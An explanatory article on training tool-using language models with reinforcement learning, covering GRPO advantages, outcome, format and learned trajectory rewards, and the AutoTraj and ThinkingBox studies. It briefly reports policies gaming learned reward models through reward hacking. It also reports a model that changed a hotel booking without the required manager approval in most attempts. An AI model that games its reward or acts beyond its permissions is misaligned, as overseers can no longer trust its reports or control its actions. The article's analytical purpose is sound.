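# Combining trajectory reward models with outcome and format rewards when training language models to use tools

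## What is being trained, and what are the three rewards?

In tool-integrated reasoning, a language model solves a task by alternating written reasoning with calls to outside tools, most often a search engine or a program that runs code. Developers can train a model to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

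Most training runs that teach language models to use tools reward a correct final answer, and many also reward output that follows a required format. Some newer methods add a score for the trajectory, meaning the reasoning and tool calls that led to the answer. Developers train a second model to give this score. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue et al., 2026) adds it to the two older rewards in a method called AutoTraj. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng et al., 2026) combines a similar score with a correctness check in a family of models called Reagent. Building and running the second model takes extra work and compute, so the trajectory score is worth adding only if it leads to better answers or better tool use than the other two rewards do alone.

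### A trajectory, step by step

Suppose the question is which river runs through the birthplace of the physicist Lise Meitner. The model writes between think tags that it needs the birthplace first, then writes the query "Lise Meitner birthplace" between search tags. Generation stops while the surrounding software runs the query and pastes the passages it finds, which name Vienna, between result tags. The model then writes that it now needs the river, searches for "river through Vienna", receives a passage about the Danube, and writes "Danube" between answer tags.

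The full record of such an attempt is a trajectory. Gong and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = (r_k, t_k, e_k)_{k=1}^{K}$$

where $r_k$ is the reasoning at step $k$, $t_k$ is the tool call and $e_k$ is the result that comes back. A rollout is one trajectory that the policy produces during training. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or runs out of room. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, also cap the number of actions. If their model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink and lets it continue.

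The passages about Vienna and the Danube in this record came from the search engine, and training on them like the rest of the text would teach the model to predict search results. According to *VerlTool* (2025), these tokens (words or pieces of words) are off-policy, meaning they did not come from the model being trained, and can destabilise it. Developers therefore mask them by marking each token 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if a tool did. Only tokens marked 1 enter the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The results stay visible as context because later steps have to build on them, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) explains for a system that queries databases.

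Jin and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven datasets when trained with masking, and 34.3% when trained without it. They tested this on one model with one algorithm, but the gap appeared on every dataset. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that the likely mechanism is unexpected text from the environment, which, without the mask, causes large spikes in the gradient, the signal that changes the model's weights. Mistakes with the mask are easy to make in code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask segment by segment as the trajectory grows, and stopping the run if no model-written tokens reach the loss.

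### Cold start, then reinforcement learning

Training usually has two stages. The first is the cold start, in which developers fine-tune the model to imitate example trajectories so that it learns the tags and the basics of calling tools. The second is reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues used 55,600 examples for the cold start and say that it reduces instability early in reinforcement learning.

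Some models skip the imitation stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a cold start with thousands of examples, but also a sister model, R1-Zero, that went straight to reinforcement learning. *ReSearch* (2025) also goes straight to reinforcement learning, for a model that searches. "Cold start" usually means fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning, but *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning before it.

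Qian and colleagues' results favour skipping the fine-tuning stage. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool calling, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.38% when they trained it by reinforcement learning alone, and 39.25% when they fine-tuned it first. However, they used only 400 examples for the fine-tuning and cut their multi-step training dialogues into single steps. The result is therefore weak evidence against AutoTraj's cold start, which uses thousands of complete trajectories.

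Whether to mask the environment's output is less settled in the cold start than in reinforcement learning. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares fine-tuning on terminal commands alone with fine-tuning on both the commands and the terminal's output. After reinforcement learning, models that had also been trained on the output kept more variety in the later part of each command, where file paths and options appear. Fine-tuning on commands alone left models worse than the base model at predicting the terminal's output, which the paper suggests may partly explain their weaker results under reinforcement learning.

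### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

AutoTraj and Reagent both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares rollouts with one another. The policy attempts the same question $G$ times, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

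$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Group sizes vary a lot: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* and 4 in *ToolRL*.

Take four rollouts for the Meitner question. One gives the right answer in the right format and earns 1. Two are well formed but wrong and earn 0. The last leaves a search tag unclosed and earns −1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is √(2/4), or about 0.71, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives ±1.22 instead.)

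The two wrong answers have an advantage of zero because their rewards equal the average. If the fourth rollout had been well formed but wrong, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be about 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. So penalizing one badly formatted rollout also changes what the model learns from the others.

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token that the model wrote in it. In the correct rollout, both search queries, all the reasoning and the final answer receive the same 1.41, whether or not they helped. The objective that training then maximises, with the mask that Jin and colleagues add, is

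$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{t \in M_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $M_i$ is the set of tokens that the model wrote in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. Raising $J$ makes tokens from above-average rollouts more probable and tokens from below-average rollouts less probable. Clipping limits these changes by removing any further gain once a token in an above-average rollout is more than $1+\epsilon$ times as probable as when it was sampled, or a token in a below-average rollout is less than $1-\epsilon$ times as probable.

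The last term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after the cold start. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Qian and colleagues leave this term out so that the model can adapt more freely to their format and rewards.

### The three rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the final state. Jin and colleagues use the strictest version, exact match. If the reference answer is "Danube", then "Danube" scores 1 and "the Danube river" scores 0. Gong and colleagues use token-level F1, which gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). Counting all three words, "the Danube river" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is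 0.5. Some tasks, such as cancelling an order, have no answer to compare. For these, a program can run a state check, which compares the database after the last tool call with the state it should be in. State checks need environments with databases that tool calls can alter, and *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated 85 simulated environments of this kind. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the conversation went.

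A format reward depends only on whether the output follows the required structure. Software cannot run a tool call that it cannot parse. Gong and colleagues assign 1 to valid output and −1 to anything else, while Qian and colleagues assign 1 if all the required fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. In *AdaReasoner* (2026), a format failure cancels the entire reward. Others use no format reward. Jin and colleagues found that their model already followed the structure. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) avoids format rewards because they can hinder exploration, and *MUA-RL* omits them so that an agent cannot earn reward for correct syntax alone.

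A trajectory reward is a score from a trained model, called the trajectory reward model, that reads the question and the whole trajectory. AutoTraj's reward model learned from pairs of better and worse trajectories for the same question. Reagent's reward model writes a critique and then gives a score between 0 and 1. Such a model could score a trajectory that looks up Vienna and then the Danube higher than one that guesses "Danube" without searching, even though both earn the same outcome reward.

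### Learned scores and fixed rules

Papers also use the name for a fixed rule that a program computes over the whole trajectory, which causes some confusion. *ARCHER* (2026) has a "per-trajectory tool reward" for calculator use. If the reference solution needs the calculator, the model earns 0.2 for calling it, 0.2 for calls that come with a result, and 0.6 for agreement with what the calculator actually computes. If the reference solution does not need the calculator, the model starts with 1 and loses 0.2 for calling it. *ASTRA* (2026) trains with an F1-style "trajectory-level reward" that balances sub-tasks solved against the cost of interaction. Neither reward involves a trained judge. *ASTRA* also grades trajectories automatically on seven qualities, including whether each call was necessary, but it uses those grades to prepare data for supervised fine-tuning.

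A rule always gives the same trajectory the same score, and anyone can inspect it, but developers can use it only on tasks with a reference solution or a property that a program can check. A learned model can score a trajectory without either, but it introduces its own errors. *TIER* (2026) distinguishes rule-based rewards that compare a sequence of tool calls with one reference path from those that check only format, valid arguments, successful execution and the answer. In its experiments, comparison with a reference path failed on longer chains of calls because it penalised valid solutions that took another route.

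### Where these rewards came from

GRPO originally used learned rewards. *DeepSeekMath* scored rollouts with trained reward models and argued that GRPO suits such models, since they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. It also tried a reward model that scored every reasoning step.

In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* abandoned this approach for reasoning tasks. R1-Zero's reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, and no trained model judged either the answer or the steps. DeepSeek's researchers had found that neural reward models were prone to reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that the policy raised its measured reward without doing the task better. They also wanted to avoid the extra resources needed to retrain the reward models. With these simple rule-based rewards, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics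 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The full R1 model was trained against learned rewards for helpfulness and safety on general requests, but only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last stage, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

*Search-R1* applied the rule-based approach to search in March 2025, with exact match as the only reward. *ToolRL* extended it to general tool calling a month later. Its correctness reward compares the model's tool calls with reference calls, so it is neither an outcome reward nor a learned score. The rule gives points for correct tool names, parameter names and values, then rescales the total to run from −3 to 3. If the reference is one call with two parameters, 4 points are available. A call with only one value wrong earns 3 of them, for a correctness reward of 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. Correct formatting adds 1.

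Later designs mostly built on these rules. *MATCH* (2026) describes some that make the correctness check stricter as training proceeds, others that penalise unnecessary calls, and others that adjust the advantage instead of the reward. *TInR* (2026) still sums a format reward and a score for matching tool calls, much as *ToolRL* did. AutoTraj also keeps a format rule and an answer rule, but adds back a learned reward model.

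## Why does rewarding only the final answer teach so little in some cases?

GRPO trains a model on differences in reward between rollouts for the same question. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed provides no differences to learn from. When some succeed and some fail, GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same credit, whether or not that step helped. A right answer also earns the full reward even if the model reached it by luck.

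### Groups with nothing to compare

Suppose the policy attempts a question eight times and fails each time. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so the standard deviation is also 0. Training software avoids dividing by 0 by either setting the advantages to 0 or adding a small constant to the denominator, which also makes them 0. Eight successes give the same result, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, shows that only the penalty for drifting from the reference model is left in the objective. Developers who have dropped that penalty get no update from the group. The group takes as much compute to generate as any other, but the policy learns nothing about the task from it.

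The chance of a silent group depends on how often the policy solves the question. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $G$ attempts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. These two events exclude each other, so

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With a success rate of 5%, the probability that eight rollouts all succeed or all fail is $0.95^8$ plus a negligible term, or about 66%. By symmetry, it is the same at a success rate of 95%. At 50%, it is $2 \times 0.5^8$, or about 0.8%.

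| Success rate on the question | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 5% or 95% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% or 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses the same formula and concludes that generating answers to very hard or very easy questions is wasteful. Learning depends on the success rate on each question, not the average over the training set. A policy that always solves half of its questions and never solves the other half averages 50%, but none of its groups provides a learning signal.

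*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight rollouts in which a model with a code interpreter got the same problem wrong every time. Four rollouts hit the limit of 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter, and a fifth hit it after a single failed call. The other three kept running code until they reached the limit of eight turns, and settled on an algorithm that tracked the wrong information. A programmer would probably say that these three got further than the four that never ran code, but all eight scored 0, so the group gave no training signal. *TRCA* (2026) makes the general point that failed rollouts can behave differently and still all have zero advantage, because their final outcomes cannot be used to rank them.

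On hard tasks, most groups of attempts can end up without a training signal. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and environments, first trained agents on office tasks with pass-or-fail rewards. A model with 122 billion parameters earned a reward at least once in four attempts on only 16.8% of the training tasks, and a model with 35 billion parameters did so on 2.4%. With groups of four, about 83% of the larger model's groups and 98% of the smaller model's would have provided no signal because every attempt failed.

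Further training does not necessarily make groups with equal rewards rarer. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents* reports that these groups persisted throughout training and that their share tended to rise. It attributes this to the policy becoming consistently right on some questions and consistently wrong on others.

Groups in which every rollout fails are usually a more serious problem than groups in which every rollout succeeds, though neither provides a learning signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats all-fail groups as the central case because the policy has no successes to learn from, whereas in an all-success group it can already answer the question. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and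 the model's relative performance. This is consistent with all-fail groups holding training back, but a weaker model fails on more problems whatever the cause of its weakness, so the correlation can't establish the direction of causation.

Groups in which every rollout succeeds still matter if developers care how the model reaches its answers. If four rollouts all answer "Danube" after two, three, six and nine searches, they receive the same outcome reward, so training does not favour the shortest route.

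### The same credit for every step

Suppose one rollout for the Meitner question finds Vienna, searches for "river through Vienna", receives the passage about the Danube, and then answers "Rhine". If other rollouts in the group got the answer right, this one has a negative advantage, and training makes both its good queries less likely. Another rollout might run three pointless searches about Meitner's prizes before it finds Vienna and answers correctly. Its advantage is positive, so training makes the pointless searches more likely.

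These errors partly cancel over many rollouts, which reduces the harm they do. Suppose the policy starts with a good query in half of its attempts and a poor query in the other half, and succeeds 60% of the time after the good query and 20% after the poor one. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.4, so a success counts for +0.6 and a failure for −0.4 before dividing by the standard deviation. The good query receives an average of 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.2, and the poor one receives −0.2. Training therefore favours the good query on average, although it makes that query less likely after 40% of the attempts that use it and makes the poor one more likely after 20%.

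Final-answer rewards are a noisy measure of how much a single step helps, and the number of attempts needed to detect a step's effect rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. In this example, the success rates of the two queries differ by 40 percentage points, and about 10 attempts with each query are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If the query changed the success rate by only 4 points, from 38% to 42%, it would take about 1,200 attempts with each. The problem is worst for long trajectories because they contain many steps with small effects.

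Gong and colleagues give uneven credit as a reason for AutoTraj but do not quantify it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) provide a partial count in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built ThinkingBox, a sandbox in which agents handle simulated business requests such as refunds and insurance claims, and sorted the failed attempts of 14 models by their main visible fault. On average, in 2.9% of failures the agent retrieved the information it needed but never made the required change to the records. In another 7.0%, it attempted changes but left the request unresolved, for example by giving a contradictory reply or skipping a required confirmation.

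Those attempts contain useful steps that a pass-or-fail reward would discourage. The true share of such attempts is probably much higher than 10%, because the largest category, tool-use errors (79.9%), can include attempts in which several calls worked before one failed.

### Right answers by luck

An outcome reward cannot separate a guess from a solution. How much this matters depends on how easy the answer is to guess. If the policy properly solves a question in a share $s$ of its attempts and otherwise guesses correctly with probability $g$, then the share of its successes that are lucky is

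$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

Suppose a policy properly solves a question 20% of the time and guesses otherwise. If the question is yes-or-no, a guess is right half the time ($g = 0.5$), and two thirds of the correct answers are lucky guesses. If the answer is a name or a number that a guess gets right 1% of the time, about 4% of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Training rewards correct guesses as strongly as proper solutions, so a dataset with many yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions could teach a model to skip its searches.

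Gong and colleagues also point out the opposite error, in which sound reasoning earns nothing because of a small slip at the end. Exact-match scoring makes this more common because it marks a correct answer wrong when the wording differs from the reference.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential study of reward models for mathematics, said the main weakness of checking only the final answer is that it rewards wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. It added that this is probably more common in MATH, the set of competition problems it used, than in other tasks, so its results may overstate the harm elsewhere.

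Outcome checks can also reward flawed work on tasks without a short answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, stress that a database query can return the expected result without being equivalent to the correct query. A query for customers in Austria returns the same customers as one for Vienna if every Austrian customer in the test database lives in Vienna. In ThinkingBox's benchmark, 477 of the 507 tasks use a state check, which passes any attempt that leaves the right records behind, whatever the agent then tells the user.

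### What the simple repairs fix

Changing the baseline, the number that GRPO subtracts from each reward, does not help with silent groups, where all the rewards are equal. *Selective Rollout* covers several variants of the algorithm, including one that excludes each rollout from its own average and one that subtracts the group's highest reward. In a silent group, any baseline taken from the group equals every reward, so the subtraction always gives zero.

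Partial credit can separate attempts that would otherwise earn the same reward. Surge AI replaced its pass-or-fail reward with the fraction of grading criteria that an attempt met, and the share of tasks on which the larger model earned any reward rose from 16.8% to 82.7%. Not all of those tasks will have produced useful groups of attempts, because four attempts that each meet half of the criteria still earn the same reward. Even so, the company reports that reward improved steadily during the training that followed.

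Token-level F1 does the same for short answers, though less reliably, because it measures shared words. If the reference is "Danube River", the wrong answer "Rhine River" scores 0.5, while a group of one-word answers with no overlap still gives no training signal. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the last rollout has an advantage of 1.73 whether the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 or 0, 0, 0 and 1. So when every other rollout scores zero, a wrong answer with slight overlap is reinforced as strongly as a correct one would be. Partial credit still gives every step in a rollout the same credit, and it cannot identify correct answers reached by luck.

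Filtering instead removes the silent groups. The best-known version is DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a modification of GRPO. It samples more questions than it needs and keeps those with at least one right and one wrong rollout (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*). *Selective Rollout* criticizes DAPO for filtering only after the policy has generated all the rollouts. At a success rate of 5%, getting one mixed group takes about three groups of eight on average, or 24 rollouts. At 1%, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 rollouts. Some methods therefore try to predict which questions will be silent before generating any rollouts.

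Filtering also discards questions the policy cannot yet solve. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* observes that selection can only move generation to questions where a gradient exists. Selection can also favour the wrong questions. If the policy guesses on a yes-or-no question it cannot solve, its success rate is about 50%, which looks like the ideal difficulty.

Larger groups are less likely to provide no training signal, but the group size needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. Keeping the chance of no signal below 10% takes 45 rollouts per group at a success rate of 5% and 230 at 1%. With a fixed budget, larger groups may not produce more signal overall. If a developer can run 64 rollouts per update on questions that the policy solves 5% of the time, sixteen groups of four give an average of 3.0 groups containing both successes and failures, eight groups of eight give 2.7,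 and one group of 64 gives slightly less than one. Larger groups do estimate the average reward more accurately, so the best split has to be found by experiment. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* reports finding no earlier comparison of selection methods that varied the number of questions against the number of rollouts per question.

When every rollout fails on a question, developers can also use outside help. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), which studies long agent tasks, lists methods that compute advantages from the failed responses, revise failures using the correct answer, or suggest actions the policy rarely tries.

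### ThinkingBox: a case where the outcome was enough

None of this means that outcome rewards fail in general. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, using only ThinkingBox's verdict on the final result. The reward is a product of checks,

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

so an attempt earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it fails any of them. There was no partial credit and no trajectory reward.

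After 50 updates, the average success rate on the 507 benchmark tasks, none of which were in the training set, rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. All five business areas improved, by between 4 and 15 points. That put the model ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.3%) and Kimi-K3 (57.4%), although both are general models without this training.

Reliability improved more. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), Microsoft's own account, reports that the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In one task, the agent was not allowed to change a $1,450 hotel booking without a manager's approval. The original model changed it anyway in 15 of 20 attempts, and the trained model never did. The model learned this from the outcome reward, without labels on individual steps.

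The researchers filtered tasks to avoid silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward. They ran the original model several times on each candidate task, estimated its success rate, and dropped tasks where the rate was most likely below 8% or at least 90%. This left 187 tasks. Each update used 18 groups of eight rollouts. A group still has about a 51% chance of being silent when the success rate is 8%, and about a 43% chance when it is 90%. The researchers also replaced silent groups during training, as DAPO does. ThinkingBox is therefore good evidence that an outcome reward teaches a lot when most groups are mixed, but it provides little evidence about tasks that the policy almost never solves.

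The same paper's smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 19.9% to 41.9% on retail tasks, but only from 1.2% to 2.4% on banking support and from 2.3% to 3.4% on consulting support. The researchers selected its training tasks by difficulty too, so it may have seen few tasks of the kinds it was worst at. They trained it by updating only a small set of added weights, and without replacing silent groups, so its results are not directly comparable with the larger model's. But it gained least in two of the areas where successes were rarest, as the silent-group formula would predict.

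Even the larger model did not learn to solve more kinds of task. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the project's post on Hugging Face, reports that the model solved 453 tasks at least once in 20 attempts before training and 446 after. The loss of seven tasks could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. The researchers call this pattern sharpening, meaning that the model became more consistent at things it could already do some of the time. PyTorchKR also notes that the project's post describes the benchmark as a test on different domains from the training tasks, while its code repository describes the tasks as coming from the same workflow domains. Outsiders cannot check because the training tasks are not public.

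Li and colleagues did not train a version with a trajectory reward, so their results leave open whether one would have helped further.

### Is feedback on every step easier to learn from?

Theorists have asked whether the weakness lies in outcome rewards themselves or in how algorithms use them. They compare outcome supervision with process supervision, in which the learner also receives a label for each step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) specifies that under outcome supervision, the learner sees what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct.

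Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome supervision is not fundamentally harder, given data that cover the relevant behaviour. Their method starts with a fixed collection of $N$ trajectories, each with only a total reward. It fits a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the steps add up to the observed totals as closely as possible. A learning algorithm can then use these estimated step rewards as if they were real. If $V(\pi)$ is the true average reward of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat{V}(\pi)$ is the value under the estimated step rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

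$$|\hat{V}(\pi) - V(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that collected the data did. The method needs eight times as much data to keep the same guarantee for trajectories twice as long. This growth is steep, but much slower than the exponential growth that researchers had feared.

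The condition on $C$ is important for tool use. If the data contain almost no examples of a step that a better policy relies on, $C$ is very large and the guarantee is useless. This is often the case for questions on which every rollout fails. The theorem also applies to an algorithm that works out which steps earned the reward, whereas GRPO gives every step equal credit. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. On that reading, uniform credit is a flaw in GRPO, and a large enough set of outcomes already contains the information needed to correct it.

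*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a result less favourable to outcome labels for a related problem, training a verifier to recognise correct reasoning. For chains of $n$ steps with no redundant steps, outcome labels require more examples than step labels by a factor of about $n/\ln n$. For 20 steps the formula gives 6.7, and the measured ratio on MATH was 4.8. This is consistent with the result of Jia and colleagues, who allow for factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, since $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$, but having to collect about five times as many examples still matters in practice.

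Step labels also gave the best reward model at every dataset size in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, from 1 to 200 per problem, and changed only the labels. Among models trained on one label per solution, those whose labels came from a large reward model did noticeably better than those whose labels came from checking the final answer. This would be expected if the final-answer check was giving good labels to solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. It also suggests that a single score for a whole attempt can be more useful than a correctness check, provided that the model giving the score has learned to judge the steps.

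## How is a model that scores whole trajectories built?

A trajectory reward model learns from examples of better and worse attempts, which its developers must first collect and judge. For AutoTraj, Gong and colleagues did this without human labels. They scored attempts with a formula, had a larger language model rewrite the low-scoring ones, and trained the reward model to score the rewrites above the originals. For Reagent, Fan and colleagues had a large model grade attempts and trained a smaller model on the grades.

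### From 10,000 questions to 7,178 pairs

Gong and colleagues took 10,000 questions with reference answers from the training data of Tool-Star, an earlier method for teaching models to use several tools. They discarded the original trajectories and generated new ones. At first they prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they planned to train, but it often answered without calling any tools, so they switched to their own reproduction of AutoTIR, a model trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to search and when to run code. It attempted each question twice, the most their computing resources allowed, with at most three tool calls per attempt.

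Of the 20,000 trajectories, 11,587 ended in a wrong answer and went straight into the low-quality group. The other 8,413 received a quality score:

$$S = 0.4\,S_{\text{conf}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{len}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{rep}}$$

The confidence score $S_{\text{conf}}$ is 0 if the trajectory contains any word from a list of hedges, such as "maybe", "perhaps", "probably" or "recheck", and 1 otherwise. The length score $S_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for the shortest correct attempt at the question and falls along a bell curve for longer ones. The repetition score $S_{\text{rep}}$ is 1 minus the share of word sequences that repeat earlier ones.

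Suppose both attempts at the Meitner question correctly answer "Danube", and 5% of the word sequences in each are repeats. The shorter attempt has no hedges, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.285 = 0.985. The other is slightly longer, with a length score of 0.9, and contains "probably" once. It scores 0 + 0.27 + 0.285 = 0.555, but would score 0.955 without that word.

A correct trajectory must score above 0.86 to count as high quality. If both attempts at a question score above 0.86, only the better one counts, unless both score above 0.9. These rules left 5,938 high-quality trajectories and 2,475 that were correct but low quality.

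When only one of the two attempts is correct, the hedge list mostly determines whether that attempt passes. It is the shortest correct attempt, so it gets the full score for length. If it contains a hedge word, it always fails because it cannot score above 0.6. Otherwise, it fails only if more than about 47% of its word sequences are repeats.

Gong and colleagues then used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to repair the low-quality trajectories. The model received the question and the old trajectory, and wrote a new trajectory from scratch. For attempts with correct answers, the researchers told it to look for redundant reasoning, unclear logic and vague words. For the rest, they told it that the answer was wrong and asked it to find where the reasoning had failed. Neither prompt contained the reference answer. They kept the repairs that passed the same tests as the original attempts, and did not retry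 those that failed.

| Low-quality trajectories | Number | Successful repairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2,475 | 1,491 | 60% |
| Wrong answer | 11,587 | 5,687 | 49% |
| Total | 14,062 | 7,178 | 51% |

The 5,938 high-quality originals and 7,178 repairs give 13,116 examples for the cold start. Each repair also forms a preference pair with the attempt it replaced, and the reward model trains on these 7,178 pairs. The pairs exclude attempts that the 32-billion-parameter model could not repair, so they probably under-represent the hardest questions.

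Some pairs show real differences in tool use. In one published example, the original attempt ran faulty code and then fixed it, while the repair used the right code from the start. In another, the original attempt began with a search that was too broad and went wrong because of irrelevant passages, while the repair searched for exactly what was needed. However, the first example could also teach a reward model to penalize an attempt for recovering from a mistake.

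The paper does not say whether any software ran the tool calls in the repaired trajectories. For the original attempts, a search engine or code interpreter supplied the results. The repair prompts require a complete trajectory with tool results between tags, which a language model could produce by inventing the results. But the prompt for the original attempts describes tool results in much the same way, so the wording doesn't show whether the repairer invented them. If it did, the reward model learned to score fabricated evidence above real evidence, and none of the tests for accepting a repair would have detected this.

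### The pairwise loss

AutoTraj's reward model is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to read a question $q$ and a trajectory $\tau$ and return a single number $r(q, \tau)$. For a pair with a better trajectory $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,\tau^+) - r(q,\tau^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the first trajectory is better. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and most reward models that learn from comparisons use some form of it.

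If the better trajectory scores 1.5 and the worse one 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If the better trajectory scores 4 points higher, the loss is 0.02. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to one minus the probability, so the pairs that change the model most are those it ranks wrongly or only just gets right.

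The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same question, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the same loss as 101.5 and 100.5, or −0.5 and −1.5. A score of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a score of 0.3 on one question need not indicate the same quality as 0.3 on another. This is a problem for AutoTraj, which gives the trajectory reward only when the score is above zero. Depending on where the scores fall, this rule could give the reward to almost every correct trajectory or almost none.

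A small addition to the loss can anchor the scores. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, trained a reward model for single tool calls with a penalty of

$$0.01\,\big(r(q,y^+) + r(q,y^-)\big)^2$$

where $y^+$ is the correct call and $y^-$ the incorrect one. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would incur a penalty of 408, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 a penalty of 0.04, and scores of 0.5 and −0.5 none. Zero then lies roughly halfway between a typical correct call and a typical incorrect one. AutoTraj's published loss has no such term.

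### What the pairs can teach

In 5,687 of AutoTraj's 7,178 pairs (79%), the better trajectory has a right answer and the worse one has a wrong answer. A reward model could rank all of these correctly just by spotting wrong answers. That ability is of limited use in AutoTraj, which adds the trajectory score only when the answer reward is above zero. It might still help with wrong answers that earn partial credit, such as "Rhine River" for "Danube River", because a low trajectory score would add little to their reward. But when several rollouts have fully correct answers, the reward model has to tell good trajectories from poor ones, and only 1,491 pairs (21%) compare two trajectories with correct answers.

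Those 1,491 pairs largely reflect the quality formula, especially its hedge list. No repair can contain a listed word, because a single one would have kept its score at 0.6 or below. The repair prompts also ban "might" and "likely". Many of the worse trajectories probably do contain hedges, because that is the easiest way for a correct attempt to fail. A reward model could do well on such pairs by detecting hedge words, and might then penalize a trajectory for noting that a source is doubtful. Taken literally, the formula also applies to text that the search engine returned, so a Wikipedia passage saying that a painter was "probably" born in 1520 could lower the score of the attempt that found it.

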